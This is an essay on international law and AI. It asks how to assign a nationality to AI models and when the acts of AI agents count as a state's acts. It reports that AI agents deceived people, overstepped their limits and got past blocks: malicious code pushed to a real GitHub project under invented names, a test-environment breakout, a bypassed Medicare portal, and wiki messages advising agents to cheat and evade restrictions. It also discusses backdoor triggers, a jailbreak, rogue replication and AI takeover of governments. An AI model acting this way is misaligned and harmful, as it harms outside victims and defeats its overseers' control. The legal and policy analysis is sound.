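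The bill is not law. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 25 June 2025, and PolicySoup's page on the bill, *No Adversarial AI Act*, shows it still with the Oversight Committee. Meanwhile, the government has acted only against DeepSeek. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* mentions an order, made public in October 2026, that banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. In November two House committees recommended extending the ban to all "PRC-developed AI models" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China).

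Their joint report, which the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published, also concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That makes this label harder to apply, because if a model's materials determine its nationality, the Chinese models in question are partly American.

### The nationality of Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, according to VentureBeat, a user intercepted the program's outgoing requests and found "kimi" in the model's internal name. Cursor confirmed the connection, and a co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed the base model from the start. Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 legally, through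 a commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company.

| Test | Nationality of Composer 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | American | Cursor released it |
| Owner | American | Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, owned the business at launch; SpaceX bought it in August 2026 |
| Base weights | Chinese | Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 |
| Training compute | Mostly American | About a quarter of the computing went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training |
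| Place of operation | Depends on the data centre | Copies can run in several countries at once |

Judged by ownership, Composer 2 stayed American only because one American owner replaced another. If a Chinese company had bought Cursor instead, Composer 2 would have become Chinese without any change to the program.

Deciding nationality by compute still requires a judgement about where to set the threshold. Under a majority rule, Composer 2 is American. If lawmakers applied the 20 per cent threshold for shareholdings to compute, it would be Chinese, because the Kimi base accounts for a quarter of the total. Cursor could then make it American by training it further with more compute than the Kimi base used. The figure also counts all compute equally, although Cursor's three quarters went into improving a model that already worked.

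Place of operation is the least useful of these tests for software. The intercepted name did not show where the machines were, and a customer's requests might go to one country in the morning and another in the afternoon. A server's location does help determine which police force can seize it.

American politicians have mostly judged a model's nationality by its base weights. When the two committees opened their investigation in April 2026, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) accused both companies of building their products on "Chinese Communist AI models". Mint reports that by November Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, had told the committees it would explore phasing out those models because of "geopolitical risk".

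Section 1532 gives a different result. Its outright ban does not cover Composer 2, because Moonshot is neither DeepSeek nor, as far as anyone has reported, a High Flyer company. Because Moonshot is Chinese, it could still be a "covered artificial intelligence company". If the Secretary of Defense excluded Moonshot's models, lawyers would have to argue about whether Moonshot or Cursor had "developed" Composer 2.

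### Fingerprints and a graph of origins

In *Models don't have passports*, researchers at the network equipment company Cisco and at VAIL, a firm that compares models, tested whether a model's ancestry is still visible after another company has retrained and renamed it (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They studied Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia is American, but its documentation shows that it built some of these models on weights from Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and others on its own weights or on those of Llama, from the American company Meta.

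They compared the models with two methods. Cisco's compares the weights, and VAIL's gives every model the same input and derives a fingerprint from the output. For each Nemotron model, they counted the Qwen models among its nearest neighbours in a catalogue, taking the nearest 15 of 184 models for Cisco's method and the nearest 100 of 1,159 for VAIL's. If ancestry left no trace, Qwen's share of the neighbours should have been about equal to its share of the catalogue.

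| Base weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen's share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen's share of neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| For comparison: Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that the documentation predicts. Nvidia's own models, the middle group, resemble Qwen no more than chance would predict when Cisco compares weights, but somewhat more when VAIL compares behaviour. Nvidia also uses Qwen models to write training data, which might explain the difference, but the study cannot rule out other causes, such as the different catalogues.

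These are averages, and the groups overlap considerably. In VAIL's catalogue, Qwen's share of neighbours ranged from 0 to 54 per cent for models built on Qwen, and from 1 to 38 per cent for those built on Nvidia's own weights. A score for one model therefore could not prove its ancestry in court. The two companies were also testing their own tools. But the argument about labels does not depend on the fingerprints, since Nvidia's documents show American models containing Chinese weights.

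Chang and colleagues conclude that a graph describes a model's origins better than a single country label. The graph would show the base weights, the data, any models used as teachers or to generate data, and the organisations that developed, hosted or modified each part. For Composer 2, it would run from Moonshot through Kimi K2.5 to Cursor's training, with Fireworks AI and, later, SpaceX attached.

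The paper accepts that a publisher's home country may still be the right criterion for sanctions or industrial policy. For spying or sudden loss of service, it proposes looking at who hosts the system, who can update it and who receives its data, and for hidden flaws, at the weights and training data. This is sensible, but an official who must approve or refuse a purchase still has to choose which links in the graph count.

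Export law offers one precedent for that choice. Under American rules, a product made abroad can be subject to US export controls if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations. A similar rule for models would need a way to value base weights. Their price would be a poor guide, because anyone can download Kimi K2.5 for free.

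### Two American models that foreigners could not use

In June 2026 the United States showed how much power a home state can have over a model it does not own. On 9 June Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took effect immediately.

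According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model, and giving any foreign person access counted as a transfer, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans.

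The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions.

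The order's legal basis is open to doubt. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export. One of the order's two grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

The government used its power over Anthropic, an American company, and this worked within hours because Anthropic ran the models itself. China could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.5 from Cursor in the same way, because Moonshot had already published the weights. A model's origin therefore gives its home state much less power once the model can be downloaded.

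The letter also did not make the models' conduct an act of the United States. The power to cut off access is potential control, much like the power to stop aid to the contras, and no US official was directing what Fable 5 did for its users. Being American did not make Anthropic trustworthy to its own government either. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

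### What "sovereign AI" means

According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure AI sovereignty. They seem to have used "sovereignty" to mean that no foreign government could turn off the systems Europe relies on.

Nvidia, which sells chips to governments that want sovereign AI, uses the term for a country's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Cloud companies often use it in a weaker sense, for a service that keeps data inside the country and under its laws, even if the provider is foreign.

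A ministry that ran Kimi K2.5 on its own computers would meet the lawmakers' definition, because Moonshot could not switch the model off. It would probably also meet the cloud companies' definition, but it would not meet Nvidia's, because the ministry did not produce the model. An American model in a European data centre could meet the cloud companies' definition and still stop working after a letter from Washington. The lawmakers' definition is about control, which makes it the most useful of the three for a government worried about being cut off.

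### Whose orders the system follows

The main objection to this view is that a system's origin is weak evidence of who directs it. If a ministry downloads a model to defend a government network and a criminal gang downloads the same model to rob banks, the two copies have the same maker, owners and materials. Chang and colleagues similarly argue that when a foreign model runs locally, its publisher may have no way to access it, update it or receive its data.

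The best reply is that a maker can hide instructions in the weights. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave when given a particular trigger, and the behaviour survived later training. A maker that did this could still give its model orders after others had downloaded and retrained it. Defence ministries therefore have good reason to care about base weights. But the experiments do not show that any particular published model contains such a trigger. If investigators found one, the strongest evidence against the maker's state would be that its officials had planted or used it, which is a question of instructions and control.

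Company law also separates a company's nationality from whether its conduct counts as an act of the state. In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice decided which state could claim on the company's behalf, but its ruling did not make the company's conduct an act of Canada.

### The three stages with a foreign base model

Suppose State A's ministry built its network-defence system by further training a model that a private company in State C had published. The base weights come from State C, while the final developer and the owner are in State A.

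In Stage 1, none of this helps B decide who disabled its server. A's officials wrote the mandate and switched the system on. C's only connection is that a private company there published a file.

A could blame C for the hospital intrusion in Stage 2, because the tendency to ignore the standing order might have come from the base weights. But even if it did, A chose the model and trained it further. B would have a claim against C only if it could show something more, such as that C's officials had used a hidden trigger.

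The tests give more sharply different results in Stage 3. The escaped system now belongs, by place of operation, to whichever state has the machines it broke into, which may be the latest victim. It still belongs to A by ownership and publisher, and to C by base weights, but neither state can give it orders. If strangers capture a copy and retrain it for long enough, it would become theirs under a test based on compute.

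Origin is more useful to B as evidence. If B recovered a copy of the escaped system, B could compare its weights with those of A's original, and a close match would support B's claim that the system came from the ministry. A match with the published base model would be much weaker evidence, because anyone could have downloaded that model.

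## The view that an uncontrolled system is a separate actor

Some writers treat an AI system as an actor in its own right once its state can no longer control it. If a system escapes from state A, state B may be able to trace it to A by finding a close match between two sets of weights. But B cannot change what the system does by threatening A, bargaining with A or offering to pay A, because A cannot control the system. People who call an AI system "American" or "Chinese" usually mean that its power belongs to that country's government. This is wrong if the government cannot direct the system, even if the government paid for it.

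### Where the idea comes from

Most writing on the AI race between the United States and China is about states. The papers in RAND's 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, examine, for example, whether the race will lead governments to miscalculate or attack each other. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also treats the two countries as the players, except at one step in the argument. It examines the theory that great powers will sabotage each other's AI projects to stop a rival from building superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. The theory depends on China expecting that an American superintelligence would end its position as a great power. That could happen because the United States used the system against China, but the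 United States might also fail to control it, in which case "the ASI itself could disempower both the US and China". Delaney adds that this would be no better for China than American dominance.

This argument gives no reason to drop national labels before an AI system escapes. Until then, China would direct its threats at the United States because the United States could still halt the project. After an escape, threatening Washington would achieve nothing.

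Cyber security analysts see a similar possibility in the nearer future. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes agents that could do what now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Their operators might lose control because of a design flaw, an adversary's interference or unforeseen interactions between agents. An uncontrolled agent "could become a threat actor in its own right". The abilities that make these agents attractive to a military also create the danger, since a program built to survive in a hostile network is well equipped to resist its owner. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that military ethicists and people worried about AI risk have neglected this problem.

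Analysts use "threat actor" to mean whoever is behind an attack, usually a gang or an intelligence service, and the term has no legal effect. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) profiles two kinds of AI threat actor with a method that analysts normally use for human hackers. One kind escapes and gathers resources. The other stays inside the institution that deployed it and goes beyond its intended limits, which today's AI systems already have the abilities to do. The owner of the second kind can still unplug it, so a system can be a threat actor without being beyond its owner's control. Bollinger and colleagues could not test their profiles, because in June 2026 they knew of no confirmed loss of control. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems (TechRadar, *When AI agents go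 rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*).

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a much broader claim, that some AI systems should be added to people, the state and enterprises as a fourth kind of "societal actor". Governments and courts came to treat companies as actors because others were already negotiating with them and regulating them, not because anyone thought a company had a mind. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think the same is now happening with AI, for instance when a bank freezes an account because its fraud-detection software has flagged it. On their test, an entity is an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They say that meeting this test does not make the software a person.

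But the test does not distinguish uncontrolled systems from controlled ones. The fraud software passes it from the customer's side, although the bank could switch the software off at any time. A tax office also passes easily, and it is part of the state, so passing the test does not make something separate from the state. The argument shows that AI systems can matter in the way organisations do, but showing that A's system is no longer A's requires the loss of control that worries the strategists and the cyber analysts.

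An escaped system would be independent of A but would still depend on the owners of the computers it ran on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. Once the copies have spread, no single party can shut them all down. Bollinger and colleagues observe, however, that the most capable agents do their reasoning through a few large cloud providers, any of which could cut them off. That would not stop a system that carried its own weights from one hacked machine to the next, as A's might, but each copy would still need somebody's computer, and the owner could turn it off after discovering the copy. Armed groups depend on suppliers too, yet they are still considered separate from the government they are fighting.

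### Force against the system and not its former owner

The most serious legal consequence concerns self-defence. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", without specifying who the attacker must be. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice described this as a right against an armed attack by another state. On that reading, B could use force in self-defence only if the system's attack were an act of A or some other state.

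Many lawyers reject the Court's reading, or doubt that the Court meant it. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, points out that the Court also explained why the facts did not fit two Security Council resolutions about terrorism, which would have been odd if attacks by private groups could never count. The article also cites a 2007 resolution of the Institut de Droit International, a body of leading scholars, that Article 51 applies in principle to attacks by non-state actors. States have acted on this view, most prominently by striking the Islamic State group in Syria without Syria's consent. They argued that Syria was unable or unwilling to stop the group itself. Syria called the strikes a violation of its sovereignty. Kreß (2026), in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond*, still finds "genuine legal uncertainty" on the point.

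*Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) offers the theory most helpful to B. Tsagourias argues that an armed attack is a fact, and that the right to respond does not depend on attributing the attack to a state or on showing that the attacker broke international law. The victim must direct its force at the attacker. Tsagourias is writing about groups such as Hamas, but little in the reasoning depends on the attackers being human. If the theory is right, B could use force against the system but would have no right to strike A merely because A built it.

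B would still face obstacles in claiming self-defence. The Court reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, so an intrusion that copies a hospital's files would not qualify, although one that killed many patients might. The Court has also asked whether an attack was aimed at the state claiming self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, it gave little weight to a missile that had hit an American-flagged tanker, because whoever fired it could not have aimed at that ship and had only programmed it to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. A could similarly argue that a system that attacked whichever network was easiest to enter had not aimed at B.

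If the escaped system runs in a data centre in State D, force against the system is also force on D's territory, even though D has only failed to notice it. *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors and the Myth of the Innocent State* challenges the objection that a state merely unable to stop an attacker is innocent and therefore protected from any response. Even if the challenge succeeds, self-defence must be necessary, and bombing a data centre is not necessary if its owner would disconnect the machines when asked.

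Treating the system as separate would also prevent B from taking countermeasures against A for the system's acts, such as freezing A's assets, though B could still respond to A's own negligence. B would lose this milder remedy in exchange for an arguable right to use force against the system, a right it will seldom need.

### Whether the system could be a person, or own itself

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, thinks most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person by passing a law, and that other states would probably recognise the result. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The same year, Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to Sophia, a humanoid robot that Chesterman describes as essentially a chatbot with a face.

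Chesterman opposes giving AI systems legal personality. He argues that the gaps it is meant to fill are smaller than its supporters suppose, and that it would give companies a reason to move their risks onto an electronic person. A legal person can also pay damages only if it owns something, so the system would need property as well as duties.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, reply that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so a system might have a duty to pay for damage without a right to vote. Their main example is an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, there is nobody to sue. Maritime law deals with a similar problem by letting a claimant sue a ship itself and have a court arrest and sell it. Leibo and colleagues suggest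 that a court could likewise seize an AI's money or "arrest" its software.

This works for ships because they come into port and are valuable. It might work for a trading program with a bank account. If a court managed to seize every copy of A's escaped system, the worst of the problem would already be solved, and the system might own nothing that could pay for the hospital's losses.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, asks who owns a system that has escaped its owner's control. In Fagan's hypothetical, a company called Parent tells its program, Orphan AI, to generate profit, and the program secretly sets up its own business using Parent's inventions. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without instructions. Fagan disagrees, relying on the rule that a cow's owner also owns its calf. On this view, the new business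 belongs to Parent as long as someone can trace it to Parent. The law could also make Parent strictly liable for what Orphan AI does, even if Parent was not at fault in programming it.

If nobody can trace the system, Fagan would treat it more like an escaped wild animal, which stops being its captor's property if it stays at large too long. Fagan argues that a firm should own an untraceable program found on a server that only it uses. On a public cloud, the program should go to the first person to obtain decrypted access, and governments could pay bounties for capturing harmful programs. The program never owns itself. Fagan notes that American law requires human beings at the top of a chain of ownership, and that a program with legal personality could evade its debts by creating untraceable programs to do its work.

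Fagan's analysis concerns American private law, and the capture rule fits government property badly. The United States keeps title to its sunken warships indefinitely unless it expressly gives them up, and A could claim the same for its software. If B captured a copy and traced it to A, A would be the owner under both its claim to state property and Fagan's own rule, though it might well prefer not to claim the copy.

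### Whether the system could be a state

The usual definition of a state comes from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. An escaped system might meet the last criterion, in the sense that it could send messages to foreign ministries and keep promises. It has no population, because a population means a community of people, and copies of the system don't count. It has no territory, because every machine it occupies is already on some state's territory.

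An uncontrolled system does not need to be a state to matter in international law. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations was an international person, although not a state, because its members had given it tasks it could not perform without that status. No state has given an escaped system any such task. Rebel groups are a closer comparison, since the laws of war bind them even if nobody recognises them. But those laws rely on commanders who can order their fighters to obey, and on courts that can punish fighters who do not.

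If the system took over an island and its inhabitants, the island might meet the Montevideo criteria for statehood. But the state would be the island and its people, with the system as its government.

### When the system comes to direct the government

A system might also take over the state that built it. The Articles on State Responsibility have a rule for humans who do this. Under Article 10, if an insurrectional movement becomes a state's new government, its conduct since the start of the rebellion counts as the state's own. If rebels burn a foreign company's warehouse in March and take the capital in October, the state owes the company for the warehouse. If they lose, the burning remains private conduct. The same principle applies to a movement that breaks away and founds a new state.

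The rule would have a strange effect in Stage 3. A's system escapes, and its conduct stops being A's. It then spends a year intruding on foreign networks before it gains enough leverage over A's ministers to dictate their decisions. By analogy with Article 10, everything it did during that year would retroactively become A's conduct.

Whether the analogy holds depends on the reason for the rule. In the *Bolívar Railway* claim of 1903, which arose from a successful revolution in Venezuela, the umpire reasoned that such a revolution had represented "a changing national will" from the start. That reason does not apply to a machine that nobody in the country chose to follow. The International Law Commission relies instead on the continuity between the movement's organisation and the government it becomes. This fits somewhat better, since the same system would be in control of the organisation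 before the takeover and of the government after it. But the Commission's text uses the word "movement", which ordinarily means people. A's citizens would also have to pay the reparation despite being the system's first victims, though the same is true of citizens who must pay for what a junta did on its way to power.

A gradual takeover is more likely than a coup, and the state would be responsible for the system's decisions without Article 10. Bollinger and colleagues report that as agents prove useful, their operators check them less and slowly hand over decisions they never meant to give away. If A's ministers end up signing whatever the system drafts, their signatures are still acts of state organs under Article 4, even if no minister has understood a document for years. The state would be as responsible as before even though power had moved to the system, so its responsibility would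 not show that it was in control.

### Two objections

An analyst can call an uncontrolled AI system an actor when deciding where to aim a defence, even though a court still treats it as a thing. No legal system treats an AI system as an actor with responsibilities of its own, as Alexander and colleagues confirm for the law of civil wrongs. But the states that bombed the Islamic State group did not have to decide first whether it was a legal person. Gervais and Nay, whose work the law firm Jones Walker summarises, separate an entity's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. They treat AI systems as agents that are not persons and whose conduct the law may attribute to developers, deployers or users.

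The objection about blame is harder to answer. If the system is an actor in its own right, its builders can blame it, and every government embarrassed by a system would have a reason to call it independent. In private law, a California statute already stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously (Baker McKenzie, 2026). It doesn't make anyone automatically liable, since the claimant must still prove the rest of the case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* goes further and describes the actions of runaway copies as "still attributable to the organisation that first deployed them". This is management guidance rather than a rule of international law, and it would attribute to the deployer everything the copies did, however long ago it lost control of them.

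Even if the system is a separate actor, A can still be responsible for its own failures. Serbia was responsible for its inaction over Srebrenica, although the killers were separate from it. A's officials could likewise be at fault for releasing a system they had not tested, ignoring warnings or hiding the escape. But A is responsible on this basis only if it had a duty and broke it. If A took every reasonable precaution, B has nobody to claim from, and Lee's doubt about holding creators responsible for what they neither knew about nor controlled leaves B to bear the loss. States could close that gap with a treaty that makes the deployer pay without proof of fault, as the space treaties do for damage on the ground, and leaves open whose act it was.

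Blycha and colleagues propose a registration scheme under which an agent that stopped reporting to its owner would lose its credentials and, with them, its access to participating businesses. A society could use this scheme to respond to such an agent without deciding what kind of entity it is. The proposal leaves open whether the law should one day recognise the agent as a person.

### The three stages

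In Stage 1 the system is not a separate actor in any sense that helps B. It disabled the server because that was its job, and a complaint to A could change what it does next. If B acted as if A were not involved, B would lose its claim and its best chance of preventing a repeat.

In Stage 2, the system is still part of A because A can shut it down at any moment, although it looks more independent after breaking a standing order. If A knows about the hospital intrusion and leaves the system running, that is A's own decision.

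In Stage 3, the view is right that A no longer controls the system. A cannot give it orders and threats against A will not restrain it, so B should direct its defence at the copies and ask their hosts for help. But B cannot bring a claim against the system, which is neither a person nor a state, or collect compensation from it. B's claim would still be against A, for A's own failures.

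## Does acting against instructions break the link? The incidents of 2026

The views first give different answers in Stage 2. The hospital intrusion is A's act under the tool and organ views, but probably not under the strict test of effective control. Lawyers have mostly argued about this using hypothetical cases. Several real ones occurred in the summer of 2026, and in one of them a government body was running the agents.

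### The British evaluation

The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for the British government. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a hacking evaluation 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that in each run an AI agent received a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and worked towards it by itself over many steps.

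The institute wanted to find out the most the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. Nobody was watching the runs live. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that read the longer technical report, the institute had not told the agents what they must not do online.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went outside the test and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. These numbers are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent.

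That agent found a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. It tried to get malicious code into the project and invented people to vouch for the code. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent disputed the warning under two false names, but the project's maintainer rejected the code. Demir told Reuters, in a story carried by Carrier Management (2026), that he thought he was dealing with a human hacker until the institute contacted him. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left notes that agents in later runs found and used.

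The institute has found no real-world harm. The worst result seems to have been that an outsider tested the malicious code in an isolated environment and the agent briefly gained access to it, according to a diagram from the technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. None of the agents tried to break out of the institute's own test environment. But the institute concedes that in several cases only an alert person prevented something worse.

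It is unclear whether the agents disobeyed anybody. They exceeded the purpose of the test, but nobody had forbidden what they did. In some runs, a configuration mistake led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside it. In others, the agent went outside the challenge even though it had everything it needed. The institute also cannot say when, or to what extent, the agents recognised that their targets were real. The closest human comparison may be soldiers on an exercise who fire beyond the range because nobody marked its edge. States have paid for such accidents, as France did for the firing-practice death in 1906.

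### Who took responsibility

In its report, the institute accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

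Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*. He writes that the operation was the institute's and not the American companies', so the responsibility is the institute's too, and he praises it for saying so. The incident report is a little more guarded than this suggests. It never explicitly states that the institute is responsible, and it does not discuss international law, but it does not blame the developers or describe the agents as independent either. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* quotes polite comments from the developers, with Anthropic thanking the institute for its leadership and OpenAI calling for better testing standards.

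Martin's principle is that whoever owns an agent answers for it. Martin seems to mean whoever sets the agent to work, since ownership in the literal sense would point to Anthropic, which owned Mythos 5. Martin's precedents are two cyberattacks of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread far beyond what their creators probably wanted. Western governments still blamed North Korea for the first and Russia for the second. This supports holding a state responsible for the unintended effects of its tools, but it is weaker evidence about disobedience, since neither program had orders it could break.

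### Were the agents acting as the United Kingdom?

Under the tool view, the agents' conduct still counts fairly easily as the United Kingdom's. The institute is part of a government department, so its staff are state organs, and they chose the task, allowed internet access and left out the filters. For Gaeta, that would be enough to attribute the conduct to the state. Boutin requires a causal link to a human decision, and would find a short one here, although Boutin's article is about military AI and the institute is a civilian body. The United Kingdom could hardly argue that the event was unforeseeable. The institute did not anticipate how severe the behaviour would be, but Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

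The organ view leads to the same result, but less easily. No British law gives the agents official status, and they posed as private software developers, whereas the officers who killed Caire had used their rank. A claimant would do better to argue that the agents acted only to finish the institute's task, without a private grudge like that of the constable in El Paso. A claimant could also avoid the question by relying on the conduct of the institute's staff.

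Whether the institute had control is harder to decide. It told the agents to solve a challenge, not to attack this project. The main effort lasted a day and a half, and for most of that time nobody at the institute knew about it. But the staff had the power to stop it throughout, and they ended every run within an hour of the alert. Under the strict test, the United Kingdom's best defence would be that nobody was watching, which the institute itself lists among its mistakes. The institute would meet the looser test of overall control because it organised the whole exercise. It also had not lost control in the sense of the rule about mutinied warships, because the agents stopped when staff ended the runs.

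No state had registered the agents, and the only registration in the case was on GitHub under false names, so the view based on registration does not cover them.

The agents were American by origin, and the view that origin decides whose act this was is weakest here. The export controls of June had shown that the US government could stop a British agency from using Mythos 5 at all, but no American official chose the task or the settings. Demir was in Texas and GitHub is an American company, so on that view the United States would have been attacking its own residents.

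The agents were not separate actors either, because they stopped running when staff shut down the machines. The record shows them coming closest to independence when notes passed from one run to another, since nobody had arranged for them to cooperate. But the institute still had to start each new agent.

So the agents' conduct was very probably attributable to the United Kingdom, but it is much more doubtful that the United Kingdom breached an obligation. The agents damaged nothing of consequence and did not interfere with any government's work. States disagree about whether an intrusion with so little effect violates sovereignty, and lawyers disagree about whether an unintended intrusion can. Since 2018, when Jeremy Wright was Attorney General, the British position has been that sovereignty is not a separate rule that cyber operations can breach. The rule against intervention requires coercion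 of a state, and the agents coerced none. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had spread to hospitals abroad, attribution would have been the same, but there would have been a serious argument that the United Kingdom breached an obligation.

### Three cases with a private operator

OpenAI ran the agents in the other well-known incidents of 2026. In July its agents broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) describes a five-day attack by 1,200 agents. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

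An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending for an internal test. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal also refused some of its requests, but the agent got past the blocks, read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident, based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

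The German case began in May. OpenAI's agents had permission only to read DseWiki, a 25-year-old website for programmers, but found a way to write on it. They filled it with thousands of messages to each other, including advice on cheating at tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits.

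These agents came closer to disobedience than the institute's did, though not all in the same way. The agents at Hugging Face broke through a barrier their operator had built, and those on the German site exceeded a read-only permission. At Medicare, the refusal came from the victim's server, and OpenAI had apparently given no order about that server.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations after a faulty setup gave them internet access. The models had been told they had no such access, so at first they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted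 that its actions would be a real attack, then went back to treating the target as simulated. The newest, an unreleased prototype, stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

If attribution depended on whether a system had broken its instructions, a court would have to settle that question first, and the answer would depend on how carefully somebody had written a prompt. Article 7 avoids this problem for state organs, and it seems the better rule for agents that a state runs, whether a lawyer applies it to the agents themselves or to the officials in charge of them.

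### Whether anyone blamed the United States

Press reports show no government blaming the United States for any of these acts. Albanese took Australia's complaint to Altman when both were in New York for the UN General Assembly. He called the breach unacceptable, said the company had taken "way too long" to report it, and announced a taskforce that would also consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions Washington only as a government that might object to Australian regulation of American companies.

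The EU also dealt with the company. The European Commission said on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, as the EU's AI Act requires. Members of the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Office to use its powers to inspect models itself instead of relying on companies' reports. In the Hugging Face case the operator and the victim were both American, so no other state had an obvious complaint.

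This fits the ordinary rules. OpenAI is a private company, and nobody has suggested that US officials told it to do any of this. The agents' American origin made no visible difference to whom governments held to account. But governments also hesitate to accuse their allies, so Australia's silence about the US government is weak evidence of what Australia thinks the law is. Martin quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier wondering what sort of crisis would have followed if a Chinese model had been responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

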